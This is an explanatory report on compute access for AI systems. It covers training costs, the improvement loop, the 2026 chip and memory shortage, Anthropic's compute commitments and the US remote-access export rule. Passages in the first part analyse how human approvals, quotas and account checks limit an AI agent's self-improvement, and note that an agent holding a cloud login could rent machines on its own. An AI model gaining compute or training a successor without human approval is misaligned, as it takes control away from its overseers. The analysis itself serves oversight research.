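# Access to Large-Scale Computing for AI Systems: Current Restrictions and the Role of Continuous Access in Self-Improvement

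## What an AI system needs to run, train and improve itself

Compute is processing power, measured by the arithmetic operations a machine can do or a task requires. An AI system needs compute, memory and electricity to answer a single question, and far more of each to get better at answering. People and companies control access to these resources through prices, contracts, account checks, internal allocation and export law. These controls used to affect only human customers, but now also affect AI systems, because developers are giving AI a growing share of AI research. A system developing its own successor has to test each idea on real machines.

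Access to computing can mean that an AI system can get a machine at all, keep many machines for weeks, or do so without a person's approval. A student with a credit card can rent one chip for an afternoon. A research team at a large developer may hold thousands of chips for a month, but only with a manager's approval.

### Chips, weights and agents

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. To run the model, a computer converts tokens into numbers, then combines those numbers with the weights by multiplication and addition to predict the next token. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

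Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The Nvidia H100, on sale since 2022, is a convenient unit because so many companies rent it out, although newer chips exist. It has 80 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to an accelerator. A model's weights must be in memory for it to run, so HBM limits how large a model one chip can hold.

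Large numbers of accelerators need a data center, a building with the power, cooling and network cables to keep them working together. *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, puts the power draw of a server with eight H100 chips at 10.2 kilowatts, including 5.6 for the chips themselves. Cooling and other losses add about 8 percent in an efficient building. The total is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, or 1.4 megawatts for a thousand.

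Most users rent all of this from a cloud provider. Shanghai Metals Market, a price-reporting firm, defines GPU rental as time-limited access to GPU hardware for a recurring fee in *Launch of SMM GPU Cloud Compute Spot Price Index* (2026). Rental terms differ in how long the customer can rely on having the machine. The firm's price list for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, announced in *Launch of "SMM Southeast Asia Compute Rental Retail Price"* (2026), has separate entries for on-demand rental, preemptible rental (where the provider may take the machine back), and one-year and three-year commitments.

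An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions on a computer, such as opening files, writing code and starting other programs. The scaffold is the ordinary program code that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. If the scaffold includes a login for a cloud account, the agent may be able to rent a machine.

### One model, two scales

*MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling AI infrastructure, calculates that Meta's Llama-2-70B needs at least two H100s to run, because its 70 billion parameters, stored in 2 bytes each, fill 140 GB. A small company or a determined hobbyist could obtain two of these chips.

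Training the same model takes much more memory. In each step, the machines run the model on a batch of text, measure how wrong its predictions were, and work backward to compute the gradient, which shows how each weight should change. A program called the optimizer then adjusts the weights. The standard optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. The usual method also keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights, because small adjustments would be lost to rounding in the 2-byte version. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same breakdown.

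| Held in memory during training | Bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Fourteen 80 GB chips hold exactly 1,120 GB, which leaves no memory for the training calculations. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) lists what the 16 bytes per parameter exclude: the intermediate results of each calculation, temporary buffers, and memory too fragmented to use. Together these can take up a lot of space. *ZeRO* gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take 3 GB and its full training state takes 24 GB, but the standard software of 2019 could not train it on a 32 GB chip.

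The chips also have to be close together, so chips rented in different cities are a poor substitute for the same number in one rack. Large training runs keep several copies of the model, each spread over its own group of chips, and after every step the groups must add up their gradients and share the sum. By the standard method, with N groups and gradients of size T, each group sends 2 × (N − 1)/N × T. With sixteen groups and 140 GB of gradients, each group sends about 260 GB per step, and a run has many thousands of steps.

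Memory decides whether training can start, and arithmetic decides how long it takes. Epoch AI gives the common rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to the gradients takes four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

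An H100 can in principle do nearly 10^15 operations a second in the 2-byte format. Real runs are much slower because chips spend time waiting for memory, the network and each other. Epoch AI puts typical use at 30 to 50 percent of the peak. *MLSYSIM* lists 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s and 46.2 percent for a run on 6,144 of Google's TPUs. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the trillion-token run takes 1.05 billion chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-hours.

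The cost of the run depends on which rental price is used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices per H100-hour for mid-October 2026: $2.74 in an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, the smaller clouds that specialize in accelerators, and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised on-demand rates. The run would cost about $800,000 at the lower price and just over $1 million at the higher. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an October 2026 update, lists Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of capacity as $5.97 per H100-hour, which would raise the cost to about $1.7 million. These figures exclude staff, data, storage and failed attempts.

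Answering a question takes far less computation than training. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations, and the training run takes as many operations as three billion such replies. At the same rate, one chip would finish the reply in a third of a second. In practice it takes longer, because a chip that serves one user must read all the weights from memory for each new token.

The cost of using a model and the cost of renting machines to improve one have also moved in opposite directions recently. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that during 2026 the price of tokens fell steeply because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while the price of renting GPUs rose.

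The trillion-token run is small by current standards. Chinchilla, which Google's DeepMind published in 2022, had the same number of parameters and took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) summarizes the Commission's thresholds: a model above 10^23 FLOP is presumed to be general-purpose AI, and one above 10^25 is presumed to carry systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch's trend line points to around 30 such models by the start of 2027. On H100s at $2.74 an hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million.

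Within limits, a developer can train a model on fewer chips by running them for longer. Fourteen H100s would need about 2.4 years for the trillion-token run, if they had enough memory for it, while a cluster of 1,024 would finish in twelve days. The chip-hours are the same, but only the cluster would finish soon enough for a developer that wants the model this year, and it is much harder to get.

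### The improvement loop

Improving an AI system usually means many rounds of trial and error, since nobody can reliably predict from theory which change will help. One round of such an improvement loop has these steps:

1. Someone picks a measure of success, such as the share of a fixed set of programming problems that the system solves.
2. A person or an AI agent proposes a change.
3. The proposer puts the change into effect, by editing text or code or by training weights.
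4. The changed system runs on the test problems.
5. A program compares the score with that of the previous best version, often over repeated runs, because scores vary by chance.
6. The loop keeps the change if it helped and drops it if not, and the record of both informs the next proposal.

Self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system thinks up changes to itself or its successor and tests them. Every step uses compute. The system runs on accelerators while it thinks up a change, and testing the change uses compute even if it turns out to be worthless.

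How much compute a round needs depends mostly on what changes. Changing the instructions, the text that tells the model how to approach a task, takes the least because nothing needs training and only the test uses compute. A test of 500 problems at 10,000 tokens each, for example, uses 5 million tokens. Changing the scaffold also leaves the weights alone, but it often makes the model do more work, for instance by having it attempt each problem ten times and pick the best result. Further training of an existing model changes the weights. It needs the full 1,120 GB of memory if every weight is updated, but far fewer tokens than the original run, plausibly a billion. Training a new model from scratch takes by far the most compute.

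| Change to a 70-billion-parameter system | Tokens processed | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 5 million in tests | 7 × 10^17 | 0.5 | about $1 |
| Scaffold code | 50 million in tests | 7 × 10^18 | 5 | about $13 |
| Further training | 1 billion in training | 4.2 × 10^20 | 290 | about $800 |
| New model | 1 trillion in training | 4.2 × 10^23 | 290,000 | about $800,000 |

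The token counts in the first three rows are illustrative, and the estimates for the two tests are on the low side because models generate text less efficiently than they train on it. Raising both estimates tenfold would not change the order. Some methods of further training need much less memory because they freeze most of the weights and train only a small set of added ones.

The kind of access matters as much as the amount. Anyone can download an open-weight model and, with enough chips, train it further. A customer who uses a private model over the network can change the instructions and the scaffold but not the weights, unless the owner offers that as a service. An AI agent with only this kind of access has the same limits, however much compute it can rent.

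Developers usually test ideas for a new model by training small versions and extrapolating. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used this method to forecast its largest model's score on a set of science questions before the model's main training began. A model with a hundredth of the parameters, trained on a hundredth of the tokens, needs a ten-thousandth of the compute. That is about 29 chip-hours, or $80, and takes sixteen H100s just under two hours. Some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so a loop that runs only small experiments can collect improvements that do not carry over, and larger runs are eventually needed.

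### What "continuous" and "autonomous" add

Continuous access means being able to use machines for as long as a series of experiments needs, without waiting or interruption between them. If each experiment takes two hours and machines are always free, an AI system can run twelve experiments a day, one after another. If it must wait six hours for a slot or an approval before each experiment, it can run only three. A series of 100 experiments, each building on the last, then takes more than 33 days instead of a little over eight.

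Each experiment uses the same number of chip-hours, so the difference does not show up in a budget measured in dollars or FLOP. But a customer who leaves sixteen reserved H100s idle for six hours pays about $263 for the wait, more than three times the cost of the experiment.

Running experiments side by side recovers some of the loss. A loop that submits four at once, three times a day, also completes twelve. But it has to choose all four before any of them finishes, so it can use results to choose new experiments only three times a day rather than twelve. This matters little when the ideas are independent, such as a list of settings to try, but a great deal when each idea comes out of the previous failure. Waiting also matters less for long runs, since a six-hour wait adds about 2 percent to a twelve-day training run.

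Autonomous access means that an AI system can start, extend and direct its use of machines without a person approving each step. Waiting for approval and waiting in a queue cause the same kind of delay, but they have different remedies. More machines shorten a queue, but approvals get faster only if the person responds sooner or approves more at once. When each experiment takes two hours, a supervisor who approves each one immediately, but only between nine and five, limits the system to four or five a day. The same supervisor could approve fifty experiments in advance, which would let the system run continuously for about four days while a person still controlled the total.

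Continuous access to computing and the ability to start jobs without human approval can exist separately. A research team may have a cluster reserved around the clock but require a person to sign off on every job. An agent with its own login and a small budget may be able to start any job on preemptible machines but lose them an hour later. Training a large successor without human involvement would require both kinds of access, on many machines, for weeks.

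### Saved checkpoints

Hardware failures interrupt training even when access to computing is secure. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites 466 job interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3's training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every 2.8 hours. One failure can halt the whole job because the chips work in sync.

Developers guard against failures by saving checkpoints, copies of the training state from which a run can resume. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the full-precision weights and Adam's averages take up 840 GB. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes a cluster from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that each server writes more than 10 GB a second to storage, so ten servers could save a checkpoint of that size in under ten seconds. The cluster saves checkpoints in the background about every five minutes, so a failure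 loses at most about five minutes of progress.

Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times over 54 days. Losing five minutes of work each time would add up to 39 hours, or 3 percent of that period. With hourly checkpoints, the loss could reach 466 hours and would average about half that, or 18 percent of the period. Frequent saving can also strain storage. Meta found that its checkpoint writes came in bursts that briefly saturated the storage network.

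Besides losing progress, an interrupted run has to wait while someone or something finds the fault, replaces the machine, loads the checkpoint and restarts the job. Meta's earlier OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks of training on 992 chips, and according to the survey, failures of all kinds took up 56 percent of the total time. Checkpoints make preemptible machines usable for training, because a run can resume from its last checkpoint after the provider takes the machines back. But the run stays stopped, with its 840 GB checkpoint in storage, until another set of machines with enough memory and fast enough connections is available.

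### Where access can be refused

An AI system first needs chips that are available to rent, and these were scarce in 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes on-demand capacity as sold out across all GPU types, with customers refusing to give up the capacity they had despite higher prices. By September, the firm's *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that supply "has gone to zero."

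Where chips are available, price limits how many a buyer can hold and for how long. Almost any business can afford the $80 experiment. The $800,000 run needs an approved budget, and a buyer spending $190 million is probably a large company or has investors.

Export controls can block a compute rental that both sides want, depending on the type of chip and the buyer's country. Other laws impose duties above a certain amount of compute without forbidding its use. A provider whose model crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, but it may continue training.

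A cloud provider can also control access through the customer's account. It can ask for a payment method, verify the customer's identity (a know-your-customer check), limit how many machines the account may use at once (a quota), and close the account. If an AI agent tries to rent machines in its own right, the provider may ask it for a name and a bank card.

The last party that can refuse an AI system access to computing is the company that owns or rents the machines. A developer divides its chips between serving users and research compute (experiments and training), then divides the research share among teams. At Meta, a program called MAST schedules training jobs across the company's data centers. Llama 3's main training used up to 16,000 of the 24,000 GPUs in its cluster. An agent working inside such a company does not have to find a seller, pay an invoice or pass an identity check, because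 the company has already done so. A person at the company decides whether the agent's job starts, either directly or through a rule written into the scheduler.

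## The shortage of chips and memory in 2026

In 2026, buyers outside the large AI developers often had more trouble finding available machines than finding the money to pay for them. Each provider had a fixed number of accelerators in the short term. Customers with contracts held most of these and were not giving them up, so new buyers could bid only for the rest. Adding more accelerators takes years and requires memory chips, which were also scarce.

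### Competition for memory factories

Computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash keeps data even when the power is off. To make HBM, manufacturers stack several DRAM chips and wire them together vertically, so that an accelerator can read from all of them at once. A gigabyte of HBM takes up more silicon than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and the same factories make both.

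Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three big memory makers, have been moving capacity from consumer memory to HBM and to DDR5, the type of DRAM that servers use, according to ITdaily's *Memory shortage to make smartphones and PCs more expensive until 2027*. An analysis on the brokerage Webull's news feed calls this "a zero-sum game" because silicon used for an Nvidia accelerator can't be used for a mid-range phone's memory. It cites forecasts by the market research firm IDC that DRAM supply would grow 16 percent in 2026 and NAND supply 17 percent, both below the historical average.

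Demand grew much faster than that. In August, IDC (2026) dated the start of the shortage to late 2025 and reported that DRAM and NAND costs had risen more than 300 percent in a year. By December, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders accounted for about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to the IDC report described in Gangwar's (2026) Android Authority article, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. That half includes more than AI orders, because phone makers also sign supply agreements. EMSNow's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* notes that Apple and Samsung use their cash and long-term contracts to secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead.

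Advance orders leave less supply for buyers who haven't placed them. With half of capacity already reserved, large buyers who lock in another 5 percent of capacity remove 10 percent of what the others can bid for. In June, IDC called buying memory on short contracts "increasingly unworkable." The shortage also affects phones. IDC expects the average phone to cost 28.7 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, and the number of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

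The forecasts also kept getting worse. In February, IDC thought the shortage would probably last well into 2027 and expected phone shipments to grow by 1.9 percent that year. In December, it forecast that shipments would fall by 12.6 percent instead. It expected new memory capacity to go to AI and servers first, with no relief until the second half of 2028. Gangwar mentions industry sources who expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

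### Reserved, on-demand and interruptible rental

Under a reserved contract, the provider sets machines aside for a fixed term, often one to three years, and the customer pays whether or not they use them. With on-demand rental, the customer pays a posted hourly price and can normally keep a machine for as long as they want, but the provider does not guarantee that another will be available later. Interruptible rental, also called preemptible or spot, usually costs less because the provider can reclaim the machine at short notice.

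Price trackers use the word "spot" more loosely, for any rental without a fixed term, so their spot prices may be for machines that the provider cannot take back. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes figures for one of Nvidia's newer chips that list spot access alongside one-year and two-year contracts.

A customer who cannot commit for a year can rent on-demand or interruptible machines, or buy a short prepaid block like those Amazon sells. On-demand rental is easy to start when machines are available. *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, the home page of the small American provider Massed Compute, advertises a one-hour minimum, no contract and setup in about 90 seconds.

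In a shortage, a customer who gives up an on-demand machine for the night may not get one back in the morning. Many therefore keep paying for idle machines, which leaves fewer for other customers. Interruptible capacity also shrinks, because it consists of machines that full-price customers have not rented. Once a customer has an on-demand machine, it is nearly as good as a reserved one for a long series of experiments, but getting the first machine is difficult, and so is getting more.

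### Rental prices

Accelerator rents rose during 2026, but there is no single market price, and published figures measure different things. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives Massed Compute's list prices for October 8, and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives implied rental prices for the B200 and B300 in late November. The A100 is the H100's predecessor, the H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's later Blackwell generation.

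| Chip | Date in 2026 | What the figure measures | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 8 | One provider's list price | $1.35 |
| H100 | October 8 | One provider's list price | $2.73 |
| H100 | Mid-October | Index of completed rentals | $2.74 |
| H100 | Mid-October | Median advertised price | $3.53 |
| H200 | October 8 | One provider's list price | $3.62 |
| B200 | November 28 | Implied price | $9.52 |
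| B300 | November 28 | Implied price | $10.85 |

An implied price is calculated rather than observed, so part of the gap between the H100 and the B200 may come from the method. Price changes within one series are more reliable. In the last week of November, the B200's price rose 4.7 percent from about $9.09, and the H100's and H200's prices also rose, while the B300's fell 5.7 percent. In September, Massed Compute raised its price for the L40S, a cheaper chip without HBM, by 10 percent, from $0.88 to $0.97.

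The median advertised rental price for the H100 was 29 percent above the index of completed rentals. EconoTimes calculated the median from the listings of 34 providers, so it is close to what a new customer would see. The index covers only customers who found a machine to rent.

### What Anthropic's filing shows about large buyers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026 but still could not get all the computing it wanted on good terms. The figures come from the prospectus for its share sale, as amended on November 2. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company, which attributed the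 loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on short-term computing contracts, priced much higher than its multi-year deals, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations.

Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so its operating loss is a poor measure of what the shortage cost. The profit margin is better evidence. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the margin, excluding those charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19 to 15 percent, largely because of the expensive short-term compute. The company's larger net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on its convertible notes and has little to do with computing.

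Compute costs took 58 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That is about $9.8 billion, and the $5.0 billion for short-term contracts was roughly half of it. At $2.74 an hour, $5.0 billion would rent about 830,000 H100s continuously for three months. Anthropic uses a mix of chips and pays negotiated prices, but a buyer on that scale takes much of the short-term capacity away from smaller customers.

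Anthropic has responded by booking further ahead. The November 2 filing listed purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments are nearly double Anthropic's annualized third-quarter compute spending.

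Some of these commitments are more binding than others. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total depends on contractual conditions or carries termination rights.

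Even a long contract does not fully guarantee access to chips. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the investment blog inter.capital. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic but also compete with it, and Anthropic has warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Partly for that reason, Anthropic plans to lease dedicated data centers for $125.2 billion over five years and to replace its short-term rentals as those data centers open.

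Booking so far ahead is risky because demand is uncertain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It loses customers to competitors if it books too little and may be unable to pay if it books too much. A small company faces the same choice without $146.6 billion in financial backing.

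Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." If it is right, its AI systems will soon propose more experiments, giving the company another reason to keep all its machines.

### Electricity and building times

A new memory factory takes several years to build, equip and bring up to full output, so orders placed in 2026 will add little to supply before 2028. Data centers can go up faster, but they need a site, cooling equipment and a large power connection. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy about 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity, which Broadcom is to supply from 2027 through 2031. That much power would run 2.5 million H100s at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip worked out earlier, and it is more than a utility can provide by reassigning a few existing lines.

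### Reasons to expect relief

Better software lets the same chips do more. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two, for example, halves the memory a model's weights take up. Anthropic spent years building a system that assigns each job to whichever Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD chip suits it. Gains like these could ease the shortage if demand stayed the same. In 2026, though, chip rents rose even as token prices fell, so the lower prices did not leave machines idle.

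Older chips offer a more immediate way around the shortage. An A100 costs half as much per hour as an H100 on Massed Compute's list, but its peak speed is only about a third of the H100's in operations per second, so each operation costs more in training. The A100 is better suited to running a finished model, where the speed of reading memory often matters more, because the 80 GB version reads memory at about 60 percent of the H100's speed. If companies were releasing older and cheaper chips in large numbers, rents for those chips should be falling. The September increase for the L40S suggests otherwise, though it is one chip at one provider.

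New memory suppliers in China could ease the shortage indirectly. IDC expected CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes NAND, to reach significant production milestones in 2026, but also expected technology restrictions to keep limiting their access to advanced manufacturing. *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments* (Liang, 2026) cites reports that Apple and Samsung were considering Chinese memory for their phones, which would leave more of the established makers' capacity for servers. Other accelerators, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, reduce the dependence on Nvidia but still need HBM.

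The best reason to expect the shortage to ease is that demand may be slowing. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimated from quarterly totals that Anthropic's revenue barely grew between July and September, and linked this to falling share prices at CoreWeave and other companies that borrowed heavily to rent out chips. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites payments data from more than 85,000 US businesses in which AI spending by the heaviest spenders peaked in July. If the slowdown continues, some of the capacity now under contract will return to the market. This had not happened by late November, when rents for the H100, H200 and B200 were still rising.

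### What $1 million could rent

The table shows how long $1 million would last a customer renting chips without a long contract. Dividing the budget by the hourly price per chip gives the number of chip-hours, and dividing that by the number of chips gives the hours of use. The table leaves out storage, staff and tax, and assumes that prices don't change. The $5.97 row is Amazon's price for prepaid blocks.

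| Chip and hourly price | Chip-hours | 16 chips last | 64 chips last | 1,024 chips last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 at $1.35 | 741,000 | 5.3 years | 16 months | 30 days |
| H100 at $2.74 | 365,000 | 2.6 years | 8 months | 15 days |
| H100 at $3.53 | 283,000 | 2 years | 6 months | 12 days |
| H100 at $5.97 | 168,000 | 14 months | 3.6 months | 7 days |
| B200 at $9.52 | 105,000 | 9 months | 2.2 months | 4 days |

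The customer could afford to run 41 H100s all year at the lowest price, 32 at the advertised median and 19 at Amazon's price.

The trillion-token training run from the previous section needs about 290,000 H100-hours. At $2.74 an hour, the customer could pay for it and have about $200,000 left for failures and restarts, but at $3.53 the money would run out just before the run finished.

Availability narrows the choice further. A patient customer has a reasonable chance of finding and keeping sixteen H100s, which fill two ordinary servers, on demand. These could run about 12,500 of the small $80 experiments, one after another, over two and a half years. The large run on 1,024 chips would need 128 servers on one fast network, all free for the same twelve days. With on-demand capacity sold out, a customer without a contract would be unlikely to find them at any of these prices.

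## The US rule on renting advanced chips remotely

On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that limits how much computing power data centers abroad can rent to Chinese companies without a license. The license requirement adds to the obstacles of price and scarcity that Chinese AI developers already face. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued it as an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the public comment period. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

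The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence," or SI, throughout to mean artificial intelligence, because an executive order made that the official term. The chips it covers are accelerators already in wide use, such as the H100.

### Why renting fell outside the controls

Export controls apply when goods, software or technology move. Shipping an H100 from California to Shanghai is an export to China. If the chip is shipped to Malaysia instead and an engineer in Shanghai uses it over a network, it never enters China. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity in this way was outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not legally buy H100s could therefore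 rent thousands of them.

BIS first restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China in October 2022. In November 2023 it added an ownership test, which also required suppliers to get a license to send chips to most other countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. The regulation gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider with a data center abroad. But the test applied only to whoever received the chips, so it did not cover customers who rented them remotely. A supplier needed a license to equip a Chinese cloud company's data center in Malaysia, but not to equip a Malaysian company that planned to rent every chip to Chinese customers.

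In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have extended chip licensing to the whole world, with different terms for different groups of countries, and added controls on the weights of the most advanced private models. But BIS's conditions for approved data centers would still have let them rent out machines for running finished models, unless the United States put equivalent limits on domestic computing.

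The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Exporters were then unsure whether the 2023 ownership test still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had restated parts of the 2023 rule. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the test predated the Diffusion Rule and remained in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes the guidance as a response to confusion in the industry. The November rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

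BIS first made limits on remote use a condition of chip sales in January 2026, when it began reviewing license applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the buyer to screen its customers and keep unauthorized ones from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users with headquarters or a parent company in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. This gave BIS some information about who would use the chips, but only for sales that needed such a license.

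Congress has been working on a more direct remedy, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access itself. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current version in 2025. The House has passed it, but the Senate had not done so when BIS acted. An earlier version also passed the House, as part of a package of China bills, but stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Industry groups and foreign governments object to giving the US government such wide power over a cross-border service.

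Two events in 2026 drew more attention to rentals. The first was a BIS review, already under way in August, of how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The second was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations since 2024, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal inquiry. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

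The Megaspeed case involves two kinds of conduct that the old rules treated differently. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes suspicions that the company sold remote access to Chinese companies, which the old rules generally allowed. Diverting the chips themselves to China without a license would already have been illegal. BIS issued the new rule within days of Huang's resignation, but Wiley calls it "long-awaited," and the August review shows that officials were studying rentals before the scandal. On November 23, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, a list of buyers that US suppliers generally need a license to serve.

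### Who needs a license

The rule does not redefine renting as exporting. It puts a condition on where the chips may go and how data centers may use them. A supplier needs a license to send advanced accelerators, or servers that contain them, to a data center abroad if all of the following are true:

1. The supplier has "knowledge" that the data center will provide computing power to certain companies, directly or through an intermediary.
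2. Those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.
3. The computing power exceeds a threshold of 12,000,000 units, which the next part converts into chips.
4. The customer will use it for something other than a commercial recommender system.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a supplier's deliberate failure to ask. A chip seller that ships 5,000 accelerators to a new company with one Chinese client cannot protect itself by leaving the client's name out of its records. BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly.

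The headquarters test is based on where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese, while the Shanghai office of a German company does not. This prevents a company from avoiding the rule simply by opening a foreign subsidiary, but providers must trace owners who may have reasons to hide.

A license may also become necessary after the chips have arrived, because export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer that can require one. If a Thai data center buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and later leases them to a Chinese AI laboratory, the owner or operator has to apply for a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the requirement applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. Putting the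 chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid it, because the rule removes the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold before November 19 have until February 17, 2027 (90 days) to obtain a license. An operator that misses the deadline would "face future export restrictions," a less definite penalty than an outright ban on the service. This may matter less to operators that have already bought all the chips they want than to those that need more next year. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals open to challenge, so disputes over existing contracts are likely.

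The exception for recommender systems covers software that picks the next video or product to show a user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Large internet companies use accelerators for these systems, and the exception lets a company such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of Douyin, keep renting the chips for that purpose. The exception is hard to enforce because a customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model. A provider that sees only the customer's power use and network traffic may not be able to tell which is running.

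The new rental control also excludes high-bandwidth memory sold by itself. This makes little difference to someone renting a machine, since every accelerator comes with this memory attached. The exclusion matters to suppliers of memory for chip factories, which face other export controls.

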